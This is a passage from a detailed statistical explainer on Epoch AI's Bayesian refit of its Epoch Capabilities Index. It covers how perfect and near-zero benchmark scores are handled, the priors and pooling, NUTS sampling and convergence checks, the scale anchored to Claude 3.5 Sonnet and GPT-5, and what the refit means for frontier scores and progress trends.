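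The previous fit did not have this problem. For an expected score of 90%, the squared error is 0.0081 if a perfect score counts as 0.99 and 0.0098 if it counts as 0.999, which is a negligible difference.

How far an AI model's ECI moves depends on its other scores. Epoch's rule for including AI models ensures that a perfect score never has to determine a capability alone. Suppose that an AI model's other scores put it at 155, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that it then gets 100% on ARC-AGI. Taking the benchmark's difficulty and slope as known and σ as 0.1, the posterior peaks at these values:

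| Cut-off | Most probable capability |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 156.7 |
| 0.999 | 157.9 |
| 0.9999 | 158.7 |

Each step in the cut-off moves this AI model's score by about one point. That would be noticeable, since Bogaart and colleagues report that switching to the Bayesian fit moved scores by about one ECI point on average for AI models stronger than GPT-4. The effect would be larger for an AI model with several perfect scores, or with perfect scores on benchmarks with little noise, because k rises as σ falls. In the real fit, the cut-off would also affect the estimates of the benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise level, and so the scores of other AI models that took it.

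Clipping can also make a perfect score count against an AI model. An AI model with an expected score of 0.9999 would score above 0.999 about 99% of the time, and clipping would turn those results into 0.999. But the likelihood uses the density at exactly 0.999, which is low for such an AI model because nearly all of its probability lies higher up. At k = 24, the clipped score supports an expected score of 0.99 over one of 0.9999 by a factor of 45. On ARC-AGI those expected scores correspond to capabilities of 167 and 189, so a perfect score would favor the lower capability. For now, many harder benchmarks can show what AI models near 170 can do, but the error grows as AI models become more capable relative to the old benchmarks.

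Clipping also causes trouble at the bottom, especially on multiple-choice tests. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. After rescaling and clipping, a guesser with 25 or fewer right answers scores 0.001, which happens more than half the time. A guesser with 30 right answers scores 6.7%. At k = 24, a score of 0.001 favours an expected score of 1% over one of 10% by 1,225 to 1, while a score of 6.7% favours 10% over 1% by 8 to 1, so five more lucky guesses can change which expected score is favoured. Under the beta likelihood, noise vanishes as the rescaled score approaches zero, but guessing keeps it at nearly six points. This affects weak AI models, which the one-point average given by Bogaart and colleagues doesn't cover.

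### Other ways to handle perfect scores

The easiest change is a different cut-off. Statisticians have used similar adjustments for years, and Kosmidis and Zeileis show how much results can depend on them. They reanalysed a study of reading accuracy in 44 children, 13 of whom had perfect scores. The original analysis squeezed the scores slightly inwards, then tested whether the relation between IQ and reading differed between children with and without dyslexia. When Kosmidis and Zeileis varied the amount of squeezing, the evidence for a difference ranged from weak to strong.

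The usual squeeze replaces a perfect score with 1 − 0.5/n, where n is the number of scores in the dataset. For the 1,324 scores in Ho and colleagues' paper, this gives 0.9996, so Epoch's 0.999 isn't unusual. But the strength of the evidence from a perfect score depends on the number of questions in the benchmark, not the number of scores in the dataset. Getting all of 1,000 questions right is far better evidence of a high success rate than getting all of 30 right. A more sensible cut-off would be half a question below perfect, which is 0.995 for a test of 100 questions and 0.9995 for a test of 1,000.

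A second option is a likelihood that allows exact zeros and ones. *Inflated Beta Distributions* (2007) does this by giving either zero or one its own probability and using the beta distribution for all other scores. Kosmidis and Zeileis point out that this treats perfect scores as the result of a separate process, which makes little sense for a test of ability. A child with a perfect reading score was simply good enough to complete all the tasks, and the same is true of an AI model with a perfect score.

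Censoring fits this better. A censored likelihood treats a perfect score as "at least 0.999" and uses the total probability above that point instead of the density there, so a perfect score can no longer count against very high capability. The choice of cut-off still matters. A perfect score supports an expected score of 99% over one of 90% by 94 to 1 with censoring at 0.99, and by about 12,400 to 1 with censoring at 0.999. Kosmidis and Zeileis's own proposal stretches the beta distribution slightly beyond 0 and 1, then counts everything below 0 as 0 and everything above 1 as 1. It estimates the amount of stretch from the data, so nobody has to pick a cut-off.

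A third option is to use the number of questions an AI model got right. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each count if luck is the only source of scatter, and it handles zeros and perfect scores without adjustment. But it leaves out the other sources of noise, so it would greatly understate the index's uncertainty. The beta-binomial distribution includes them by letting the AI model's success rate on the benchmark vary around the curve according to a beta distribution. The number of correct answers then varies by luck around that rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two distributions on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, and found that the beta-binomial fitted better.

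The next table compares these treatments of a perfect score, with k = 24 throughout. Each entry is a support ratio, and a value below 1 in the last column means the perfect score is evidence against the higher capability.

| Treatment | 99% over 90% | 99.99% over 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Clip at 0.99 | 8 | 0.01 |
| Clip at 0.995 (half a question out of 100) | 38 | 0.02 |
| Clip at 0.999 (Epoch) | 1,225 | 0.02 |
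| Censor at 0.999 | 12,400 | 2.2 |
| Beta-binomial, 100 questions | 40 | 1.5 |
| Beta-binomial, 1,000 questions | 3,900 | 2.5 |
| Binomial, 100 questions | 13,800 | 2.7 |

The beta-binomial gives a long test more weight than a short one and never penalises an AI model for a perfect score. Compared with it, Epoch's cut-off is about right for a benchmark with just under 600 questions and much too strong for one with 100. (An actual beta-binomial fit would probably give a larger k, because σ would no longer include luck with questions.) For 100 questions, the half-question rule is close to the beta-binomial in the first column, but in the last column it has the same flaw as all clipping.

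The drawback is that Epoch would need the number of questions for every score. Some benchmarks give partial credit, so there is no count of right answers, and a published score can be an average over several attempts. Epoch could use the beta-binomial where counts exist and a censored beta elsewhere. In the meantime, it could refit the index with a few different cut-offs and publish how much each AI model's position changes, which would need no new data.

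Giving each benchmark a ceiling deals with a related problem, which is that AI models can get stuck just below 100%. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, so that even an ideal AI model scores 95%. Without a ceiling, an AI model with a capability of 175 has an expected score of 99.8% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope. If it scores 95% and k is 24, the likelihood favours a capability of 159 over the true 175 by about 27 to 1. Epoch's rescaling removes the problem for benchmarks whose errors have been counted. For the rest, the fit could estimate a ceiling along with the difficulty and slope. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) describes an IRT model that has a ceiling and a guessing rate for each question.

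The index has only one score per AI model on each benchmark, so it has much less data to estimate a ceiling from. Until several strong AI models have levelled off at the same score, a benchmark with a low ceiling looks much like a hard benchmark with a shallow slope. Adding a ceiling also doesn't remove the need to handle perfect scores, since an AI model that reaches the ceiling would have a rescaled score of 1, where the beta likelihood would still fail.

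## Priors, constraints and sampling

A Bayesian fit needs a prior for every unknown as well as a likelihood. Epoch AI's priors for capability and difficulty are so wide that the estimates for AI models and benchmarks nearly always depend on the scores alone. The priors for slope and noise level are narrower, and the fit adjusts their width to the data.

### The priors

Epoch works on a raw scale, where a typical benchmark has a slope of 1, and converts the results to ECI points afterwards. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 per ECI point, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. If a typical benchmark lies between them, at about 0.13, one raw unit equals about 7.7 ECI points.

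| Unknown | Prior |
|---|---|
| Capability of each AI model, C | Uniform(−50, 50) |
| Difficulty of each benchmark, D | Uniform(−50, 50), with all difficulties adding up to 0 |
| Slope of each benchmark, α | LogNormal(0, τ_α), with all slopes multiplying to 1 |
| Noise level of each benchmark, σ | LogNormal(ln σ_median, τ_σ), cut off at 0.5 |
| Spread of the slopes, τ_α | LogNormal(ln 0.5, 0.5) |
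| Typical noise level, σ_median | LogNormal(ln 0.1, 0.5) |
| Spread of the noise levels, τ_σ | LogNormal(ln 0.5, 0.5) |

Uniform(−50, 50) makes every value between −50 and 50 equally probable and rules out all others. By the estimate above, that range is about 770 ECI points wide, while only 44 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Claude Fable 5.2.

A flat prior on capability does not give a flat prior on expected scores. On a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the expected score is between 10% and 90% only if capability is between −2.2 and 2.2, which is 4.4% of the prior's range. The prior therefore gives a 96% probability that an AI model's expected score on this benchmark is below 10% or above 90%. This is implausible, but a few middling scores are enough to outweigh the prior.

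A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. In LogNormal(m, s), m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that bell curve, so the quantity's median is exp(m). If τ_α is 0.5, 90% of slopes lie between 0.44 and 2.3. ARC-AGI's slope is 2.6 times WeirdML's, and two slopes drawn at random from this distribution would differ by at least that factor about one time in six.

The slopes' log-normal prior keeps them positive. Reversing the sign of every capability, difficulty and slope leaves all the expected scores unchanged, so a fit that allowed negative slopes would have a mirror-image solution in which the best AI models had the lowest capabilities.

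The noise levels are typically near 0.1. The beta likelihood requires a cut-off at 0.5, which removes less than a thousandth of the distribution when the median is 0.1 and the spread is 0.5.

### Partial pooling

The last three rows of the table are hyperpriors, meaning priors on the numbers that set the shape of other priors. They make the statistical model hierarchical, so it estimates τ_α from all the benchmarks together. If most slopes are similar, τ_α is small and the model needs strong evidence to give a benchmark an unusual slope. A wide spread of slopes makes τ_α large, so each benchmark's own scores have more influence on its slope. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

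In an invented example, only three AI models of similar capability have taken a benchmark. From their scores alone, the estimated slope is 3, but the standard error on its logarithm is 0.8, so anything from 0.8 to 11 is plausible. If τ_α is 0.5, the pooled estimate of the log slope is a weighted average of ln 3 and the overall mean of 0, and the weight on ln 3 is 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.8²), or 28%. With 48 such AI models, the standard error would fall to 0.2 and the weight would rise to 86%.

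| | 3 AI models | 48 AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from the benchmark's own scores | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Weight on those scores | 28% | 86% |
| Pooled slope | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 90% credible interval | 0.7 to 2.7 | 1.9 to 3.5 |

Pooling stops a chance pattern in three scores from making a new benchmark one of the most influential in the index. It also makes the fit understate the slope of a truly steep new benchmark until more AI models have taken it.

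The hyperpriors have little influence. With 59 well-measured slopes, the data would determine τ_α to within about 9%, while its hyperprior allows values less than half or more than twice 0.5.

Epoch doesn't pool difficulties, which affects its estimates for very hard benchmarks. Suppose the best AI model scores 2% on a new one. The benchmark's difficulty must exceed the AI model's capability by 3.89 divided by the slope, which is 19 ECI points if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI and 49 if it is as shallow as WeirdML. The score alone isn't enough to tell which slope is right. Ho and colleagues thought their fit probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most scores on them came from the flat bottom of the curve. Pooling the slopes helps by making extremely shallow ones improbable. Pooling the difficulties as well would pull estimates for the hardest benchmarks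 towards the average, even for those that really are that hard. Pooling capabilities would do the same to the best AI models, especially new ones with few scores. Epoch's flat priors avoid this but give wider ranges.

### Fixing the raw scale

The scores can't determine where zero lies on the raw scale or how big a unit is. The flat priors don't settle this either, because they give nearly all of the equivalent solutions the same density. Without further constraints, the posterior would include a long ridge of these solutions.

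Epoch's two constraints pick one solution from the ridge. Here is how they work on three invented benchmarks and an AI model with a capability of 4.5:

| | Slope before | Difficulty before | Slope after | Difficulty after | Expected score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | −2 | 82% |
| Benchmark B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Benchmark C | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 12% |

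The difficulties average 4, so subtracting 4 from every difficulty and capability makes the difficulties add up to 0. The slopes multiply to 8 and their geometric mean is 2 (the cube root of 8), so halving each slope makes the product 1. Doubling the difficulties and capabilities offsets the halving. The AI model's capability goes from 4.5 to 0.5 after the subtraction, then to 1 after the doubling. On benchmark B, slope × (capability − difficulty) is 1 both before the halving and doubling (2 × 0.5) and after (1 × 1), so the expected score stays at 73%.

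The old procedure got the same result by fixing the difficulty and slope of a single benchmark, WinoGrande. When Ho and colleagues fixed other benchmarks instead, the estimates barely changed. Epoch's new constraints use every benchmark, so no single one defines the unit. Adding a hard benchmark raises the average difficulty and so lowers every raw capability, but the later conversion to a scale with fixed points at 130 and 150 cancels this out.

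The noise levels and the three shared quantities raise the number of unknowns from 382 to 444, and the two constraints leave 442 of them free.

### AI models that score near 100% on everything

Suppose an AI model answers all 100 questions correctly on each of four benchmarks with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope. If luck is the only source of noise, a capability of 150 is far too low to explain these scores, while 190 and 300 both fit them almost perfectly. The scores therefore set a lower limit of around 176 on the model's capability but no upper limit.

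A flat prior treats ECI scores of 190 and 300 as equally probable, so the posterior would be nearly level from about 176 to the prior's upper bound. The published score would then depend almost entirely on that arbitrary bound. The posterior mean would be about 340 with a bound of 500 and about 590 with a bound of 1,000.

Epoch's actual likelihood would produce a different and less obvious error. It clips a perfect score to exactly 99.9%, which counts against very high capabilities. With a noise level of 0.1 and known difficulties and slopes, four perfect scores would give this AI model an ECI of about 167, with a 90% credible interval of about 164 to 172. The upper end of that interval comes from the clipping rule, even though the result looks like a good measurement.

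The entry rule excludes such AI models by requiring at least four rescaled scores between 0.1 and 0.9. In that range, the curve is steep enough for scores to limit the capability estimate from both above and below. At a noise level of 0.1, four such scores give an estimate with a standard error of about 1 to 1.5 ECI points on benchmarks like ARC-AGI and 2.5 to 4 points on ones like WeirdML.

Under the earlier rule, four scores of any size were enough. Epoch AI still gives that minimum in its FAQ and says it keeps scores "stable and fair". An AI model with scores of 97%, 98%, 99% and 1% would pass the old rule and fail the new one. Excluding it is right, because its scores place its capability well above the difficulty of three benchmarks and well below that of the fourth, and the gap between could be large.

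The new rule can exclude the most capable AI models, which readers most want to compare. An AI model at 174 has an expected score between 10% and 90% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI only if the benchmark's difficulty is between about 164 and 184. For a slope like WeirdML's, the range is 147 to 201, and WeirdML's own difficulty is just outside it. Epoch therefore needs a steady supply of hard benchmarks to keep scoring the best AI models.

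The rule also creates a small selection effect. An AI model with three middling scores and an expected score of 92% on a fourth benchmark is included only if it scores slightly lower than expected on the fourth.

### No dates, developers or compute

Epoch uses only benchmark scores and makes no assumptions about how capability relates to an AI model's release date, its developer or the computing power used to train it, although all three are informative. For example, a developer's new flagship is usually better than its last one.

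Suppose a flagship model scored 160 and its successor comes out six months later. A trend of 14 points a year predicts a score of about 167 for the successor, give or take 5. If its benchmark results alone put it at 172, give or take 3, combining the two estimates gives 170.7, give or take 2.6. The range narrows slightly, but the estimate moves more than a point towards the trend.

Including the trend in the prior would be a bad trade-off for an index whose main uses include measuring that trend. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. With the trend in the prior, the fit would have pulled the model's score toward that prediction and made the gap look smaller. Ho and colleagues' finding that capabilities rose roughly linearly with time is also more convincing because they estimated capabilities without using dates.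 The same goes for comparisons between developers.

The loss is greatest for AI models with few scores. Researchers who extended the index to four skills had too little data for each skill, so they added priors that favoured improvement from one release to the next. Epoch can do without these priors because it estimates a single capability and has at least four middling scores per AI model.

### Sampling the posterior

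The invented AI model in the introduction had three possible capability values, so a small table was enough to calculate its posterior. Epoch's Bayesian model has 442 free unknowns, and even with only ten candidate values for each, the table would need 10^442 rows. Epoch instead generates posterior draws, each a set of plausible values for all the unknowns.

Epoch wrote the statistical model in PyMC, a Python package for Bayesian statistics, and uses its No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS). This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which each draw starts from the previous one. Hoffman and Gelman (2011), in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, describe the method with a physical analogy. Picture a ball on a surface with one horizontal direction for each unknown. The surface is low where the posterior probability is high. Each draw then goes as follows:

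1. Give the ball a push in a random direction.
2. Follow its path in small steps, using the slope of the surface at each point to work out how it speeds up, slows down and turns.
3. Extend the path by one step, then two, then four and so on, choosing at random each time whether to extend it forwards or backwards in time.
4. Stop when the path begins to double back on itself. Pick one of the points along it as the next draw, by a rule that makes the draws follow the posterior in the long run.

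Because the sampler stops each path at a U-turn, the user doesn't have to choose a path length. Paths that are too short produce draws that barely differ from one another, and paths that are too long waste time returning to where they started. Epoch lets a path double at most ten times, which limits each draw to 1,023 steps.

Simpler samplers move at random and slow down badly as unknowns are added. Hoffman and Gelman's figures imply that with ten times as many unknowns, a random-walk sampler needs about 100 times as much computation per independent draw, while the family of methods that includes NUTS needs only about 18 times as much.

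NUTS still samples inefficiently when unknowns are strongly correlated. If a benchmark's difficulty goes up, the capabilities of the AI models tested on it must also go up, or the slope must change, to keep the expected scores near the observed ones. The probable values then lie in a long, narrow valley that runs diagonally across the surface. For two unknowns with a correlation of 0.99, the valley is about 14 times as long as it is wide. The steps must be small enough for the width, so NUTS needs many of them to cover the length.

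The remedy is a mass matrix, which in effect makes the ball heavier in some directions than in others. A diagonal mass matrix, PyMC's default, adjusts each unknown separately, which doesn't help when the valley runs diagonally. A dense one also uses the correlations between unknowns and can turn the valley into something close to a round bowl. *Selecting the Metric in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2019) explains that sampling from a bell-shaped posterior becomes much easier if this adjustment matches the posterior's own spreads and correlations, but nobody knows those before sampling. A dense matrix also requires more computation. According to *Preconditioning Hamiltonian Monte Carlo by minimizing Fisher Divergence* (2026), the computation needed to prepare it grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, and the computation for each step grows with the square. This is manageable for about 440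 unknowns.

Epoch estimates the correlations in a pilot run, then uses a dense matrix in the main run. Both runs use four chains, which are separate sequences of draws. The tuning steps adjust the sampler and don't count as draws.

| Per chain | Tuning steps | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot run, diagonal matrix | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Main run, dense matrix | 500 | 1,000 |
| Alternative: one run, diagonal matrix | not stated | about 12,000 |

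The two runs total 3,500 iterations per chain, less than a third of the alternative. The pilot run can be rough because the mass matrix affects how quickly the sampler explores the posterior, but not the posterior itself. Epoch says the shortcut doesn't change the results.

Epoch also sets a target acceptance rate of 0.95. The acceptance rate measures how accurately the simulated path follows the true one, and a higher target forces smaller steps. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models* (2013) gives 0.651 as the standard optimum, but the simulation began to break down at that rate in its hierarchical test problem. Hierarchical posteriors often have a funnel shape, and the ECI's pooled slopes could produce one. The slopes can vary widely when τ_α is large but must all be close to 1 when it is small, so steps that suit the wide part of the funnel are too big for the narrow part.

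### Checking the draws

When a step is much too big for the local shape of the surface, the simulated path goes far off course and the sampler records a divergence. Divergences suggest that the sampler is missing part of the posterior, so Epoch does not accept any.

R-hat tests whether the chains agree by comparing the variance of all the draws combined to the average variance within each chain. It is close to 1 when the chains have similar distributions. Suppose an AI model's capability has a standard deviation of 2 ECI points within every chain, but three chains average 150 and the fourth averages 151. R-hat is then about 1.03. Epoch requires an R-hat of at most 1.01, so it would reject this run. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) recommend that limit and at least four chains in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*. The run would have passed under the older limit of 1.1, but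 they found that R-hat can fall below 1.1 well before the chains have converged.

The effective sample size (ESS) accounts for the correlation between successive draws. An ESS of 400 means the draws carry as much information as 400 independent ones. For a capability with a posterior standard deviation of 2 points, the simulation error in the mean is then 2/√400, or 0.1 points. Epoch requires an ESS of at least 400 for every unknown, again in line with Vehtari and colleagues.

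Epoch's requirement applies to the bulk ESS, which measures how well the draws determine the centre of the distribution. The ends of the published ranges depend on the tails, which a sampler can explore less well than the centre. Vehtari and colleagues strongly suggest checking the percentiles separately when reporting intervals. In this example, the simulation error at each end would be about 0.2 points if the effective sample size in the tails were also 400, and about 0.4 if it were 100. Errors of that size hardly matter for a range more than six points wide, but adding a tail requirement would take Epoch almost no effort.

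If the main run fails any check, Epoch repeats it with more draws, up to 16,000 per chain. As a last resort, it goes back to the diagonal matrix with up to 32,000 draws.

The checks can miss problems. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local R-hat to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, call the diagnosis of convergence "an essentially unsolved problem". If the posterior has two separate peaks and all four chains settle on the same one, they will agree and every check may pass. In the four-skill version, six of ten runs settled on one solution and four on another that described the scores equally well. Four runs picked at random from those ten would all have agreed only about 8% of the time, so four chains are a reasonable safeguard when the peaks are about equally easy to reach, but a poor one when the second peak is hard to find.

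Even perfect sampling would show only that the draws represent the posterior implied by Epoch's priors and likelihood, not that those assumptions are right. Ho and colleagues, for example, replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two shapes imply different gains in capability when a score rises from 90% to 99%, yet a sampler could pass every convergence check with either. Cross-validation, which fits the statistical model to some scores and predicts the rest, is a better test of the assumptions. In this case it couldn't distinguish between the shapes, with typical errors of 9.7 percentage points for the line and 9.9 for the curve.

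## From posterior draws to published scores

The sampler's draws are on the raw scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 can have different values in every draw. Epoch AI converts each draw to ECI points separately, so that Sonnet always lands on 130 and GPT-5 on 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (capability − Sonnet's capability) / (GPT-5's capability − Sonnet's capability)

The capabilities on the right are raw values from the same draw. Here are three invented draws:

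| | Sonnet | GPT-5 | Newer AI model | Calculation | Newer AI model's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 130 + 20 × 4/2 | 170 |
| Draw 2 | 1.2 | 3 | 5 | 130 + 20 × 3.8/1.8 | 172.2 |
| Draw 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 130 + 20 × 4/2 | 170 |

The newer AI model has the same raw capability in draws 1 and 2, but its ECI is 2.2 points higher in draw 2 because Sonnet is closer to GPT-5. Twenty ECI points cover 1.8 raw units in draw 2 instead of 2, so the two units between GPT-5 and the newer AI model convert to more points. In draw 3, every raw value is half a unit higher than in draw 1, and the ECI stays the same.

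### How the anchors affect the ranges

Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty on the ECI scale because the conversion puts Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every draw. Their capabilities are not known any more exactly than those of other AI models. The conversion moves their uncertainty into the other models' ranges, which describe each model's position relative to these two.

The effect depends on where an AI model is on the scale. The first two columns of numbers below show roughly how much another AI model's ECI changes if the raw estimate for one anchor rises by the equivalent of one ECI point and nothing else changes. The last column shows the standard deviation that the anchors add if each is uncertain by one point and their errors are independent.

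| AI model's ECI | Sonnet one point higher | GPT-5 one point higher | Uncertainty from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −3.0 | +2.0 | 3.6 |
| 110 | −2.0 | +1.0 | 2.2 |
| 140 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| 160 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 1.6 |
| 174 | +1.2 | −2.2 | 2.5 |

The anchors' errors partly average out halfway between them. Outside the anchors, the conversion extrapolates, and errors grow with distance. If the uncertainty from an AI model's own scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, its 90% credible interval is about 5.5 points wide at 140 and 9.6 points wide at 174. These figures assume independent errors, but the actual figures will differ because many AI models took the same benchmarks, which makes their errors in the real posterior dependent.

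The former fit rescaled every refit to the same two anchors, so its ranges should follow a similar pattern. They do in the data that Epoch AI used for its trend analysis of 1 September 2026:

| ECI | AI models | Median width of the 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 25 | 22 points |
| 110 to 115 | 10 | 13 points |
| 128 to 132 | 12 | 6.6 points |
| 138 to 142 | 14 | 4.8 points |
| 148 to 152 | 16 | 3.4 points |
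| Above 160 | 4 | 5.9 points |

The counts leave out the anchors. The ranges are narrowest around GPT-5, not halfway between the anchors, probably because Sonnet's position was less certain than GPT-5's and an error in Sonnet's position has no effect on an AI model at 150. The anchors probably don't fully explain the widest ranges. Many of the weakest AI models date from 2023, and their results come mostly from a few old benchmarks.

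The width of a range therefore depends partly on Epoch's choice of anchors. Epoch AI says it may revisit the choice as new AI models and benchmarks come in. If it replaced Sonnet with an AI model from 2026, the ranges at the frontier would shrink and those for old AI models would grow, without any new evidence about either. Epoch could also fix the average of several AI models at each end. With ten at each end and independent errors of one point each, the uncertainty in each average would be only about 0.3 points, but the scale would be harder to remember than one that sets GPT-5 at 150.

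Scores depend even on the thinking setting used for an anchor model. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which extends Barry's earlier version to four skills, also includes a rebuilt index with a single capability. That index treats each thinking setting as a separate model and assigns 150 to GPT-5 at medium effort, whereas Epoch uses GPT-5's best score on each benchmark. If the medium setting were one point weaker than Epoch's GPT-5, fixing it at 150 would stretch the scale by a factor of 20/19 and turn a 169 into a 171. Scores from the two indices therefore aren't interchangeable, even though the anchors in both are called Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

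### The mean and the percentiles

The main sampling run produces 4,000 draws, so each AI model has 4,000 ECI values. Epoch publishes their mean as the score. The 90% credible interval leaves out roughly the lowest 200 and highest 200 values.

The mean is the number with the smallest average squared distance from the draws. The gap between two published means also equals the average gap across the draws, which isn't generally true of medians. But a few extreme draws can move the mean. If 90% of an AI model's draws were at 144 and 10% were at 156, the median would be 144 but the mean would be 145.2. The old procedure published the best-fitting value and used its refits only for the range, so a long tail widened the range without moving the score, whereas under the new procedure it also moves the score.

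The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile leaves a 5% probability on each side. The four-skill researchers instead used a highest-density interval for their single-capability index, which is the shortest range that contains 90% of the posterior. The two ranges are the same if the posterior is symmetrical with a single peak. If it has a long upper tail, the highest-density interval sits lower and leaves out more of that tail. Epoch's range suits readers who want to know how high or low a score could plausibly be. For a roughly bell-shaped posterior, dividing the width of Epoch's range by 3.3 gives the standard deviation.

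### How far scores moved

Bogaart and colleagues report that the switch moved scores by about one ECI point on average for AI models stronger than GPT-4 and didn't notably change any frontier AI model's score. One point is about 26 days of progress at 14 points a year. It is also well within most of the old ranges, which were typically three to seven points wide for these AI models.

A one-point shift can still reorder AI models whose scores are close. In the September data, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 all scored between 161.0 and 162.5. Changes in their order would mean little, since their ranges overlapped almost completely.

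The average leaves out the weaker AI models, almost 90 of which scored below GPT-4 in September. Their scores probably moved further. If a change in Sonnet's estimated position moves an AI model at 169 by one point, it moves StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, which was at 54, by about five points in the opposite direction. A change in GPT-5's position moves StableLM about twice as far as it moves the model at 169. Weak AI models also have more benchmark scores near zero, where the new likelihood differs most from least squares. Anyone comparing AI models from 2023 should look up their new scores rather than assume a change of about a point.

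Bogaart and colleagues call the new ranges better justified. Some should be wider than before, especially where an AI model's few scores happened to agree and the bootstrap range came out too narrow. Others may have narrowed, especially very lopsided ones such as Qwen3-Max's, because the Bayesian fit never counts an unusual score more than once.

### New method or new data

GPT-6 Astra's score rose by more than the average. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put it at 166 on 16 September 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues put it at 169 on 11 November. Because Epoch rounded both figures, the true change could be from two to four points.

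The switch to the Bayesian fit and eight weeks of data collection both happened between those dates. Separating their effects would require the score that the former fit gives Astra on the November data. If that score were 168, for example, new data would account for two of the three points and the method for one. An average shift of one point doesn't rule out a shift of three for a particular AI model. However, a three-point shift at the top of the index would be hard to describe as no notable change, so new data probably explain most of the rise.

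Such a rise is plausible for a new AI model. Astra wasn't in Epoch's data on 1 September, so its score of 166 was at most about two weeks old and probably rested on few benchmarks. Suppose the early results put it at 166 with a standard deviation of two points. A middling score on a new benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, with a noise level of 0.1, would give a second estimate about as precise as the first. If that second estimate were 172, the combined estimate would be 169.

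An AI model's score can also move when it has no new results, because Epoch fits all the AI models together. New results for GPT-5 that raised its estimated capability by half a point would lower Astra's score by about 0.9. The former fit had the same property. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 161.06 in the data of 1 September to a rounded 162 in Lee's article 15 days later, a rise of at least 0.4 points with no change of method. A chart that combines ECI scores downloaded in different months will therefore contain small jumps unrelated to progress. Downloading all the scores again on the same day avoids this.

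### Claude Fable 5.2 and the trend

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record score of 174, beating GPT-6.2 Astra's 169. Both scores come from the Bayesian fit, so the five-point lead doesn't depend on the change of method. It is less clear what the lead means for useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

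Comparing Fable 5.2 with the trend is harder. Epoch's September analysis fitted a straight line to 13 reasoning models that each had the highest score when released, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line rises by 14.2 points a year. Extended to 9 November, it predicts a score of 167.9, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.4 to 173.9. The interval combines the uncertainty of the line, estimated from 500 bootstrap refits, with the usual scatter of record-setting models around it.

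Fable 5.2 is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of it, and at the upper end of the interval. But the line comes from the previous fit and September's data, while Fable 5.2's score of 174 comes from the Bayesian fit and November's data. Astra's score rose three points from September to November. If the same changes raised Fable 5.2's score by as much, it would be 171 on the September scale, three points above the line and well inside the interval. Bogaart and colleagues say it scored above the pre-Astra trend, which holds either way, and they call it "just one data point". They raise the possibility that AI's contributions to AI research are speeding up progress, but a single score this uncertain is weak evidence for that.

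Epoch AI does not appear to have re-estimated the trend with the Bayesian fit. Its list of Barry's publications includes the September estimate and the November methodology report but no newer estimate of the trend, and Bogaart and colleagues still link to the September analysis when they discuss the rate of progress. The figure of 14 points a year therefore comes from the previous fit.

The change of method alone is unlikely to alter that figure much. The 13 AI models span 1.74 years. If the Bayesian fit lowered the earliest score by one point, raised the latest by one, and shifted the others linearly by date, the rate would rise by only 1.15 points a year. The opposite shift would lower it to about 13 points a year, still more than twice the 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The ratio of the two rates is what matters, because the size of an ECI point is arbitrary.

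New AI models could change the estimate more than the method does. Adding Fable 5.2 to the September line with a score of 174 would raise the rate from 14.2 to about 15.6 points a year. With a score of 171, the rate would be about 14.9. So if the three-point adjustment is right, half of the apparent speed-up would come from mixing scores from different fits. A proper estimate would use scores from the same fit for every AI model.

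Epoch could easily fit a line to the record-setting AI models in each of the 4,000 posterior draws, then publish the mean and percentiles of the 4,000 rates. The main difficulty is deciding which AI models set records. Three of the 13 in the September analysis (o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5) beat the previous best by less than one point, so they would fall behind it in many draws. The four-skill researchers handled this by identifying the records again in every draw, separately for each skill.

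That approach has a bias of its own, because uncertainty alone can create records. If two AI models are equally capable and each score has a standard deviation of two points, the higher score will be about 1.1 points too high on average. The four-skill researchers limited this bias by leaving out AI models with very uncertain scores, apart from some frontier releases. For Epoch, it could make recent progress look too fast, because the newest AI models tend to have the fewest benchmark scores and are the furthest above the anchors.

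## The probability that one AI model is more capable than another

Each posterior draw contains a capability value for every AI model. The probability that one AI model is more capable than another is the share of draws in which the first model's value is higher. If it is higher in 2,880 of the 4,000 draws, the probability is 72%.

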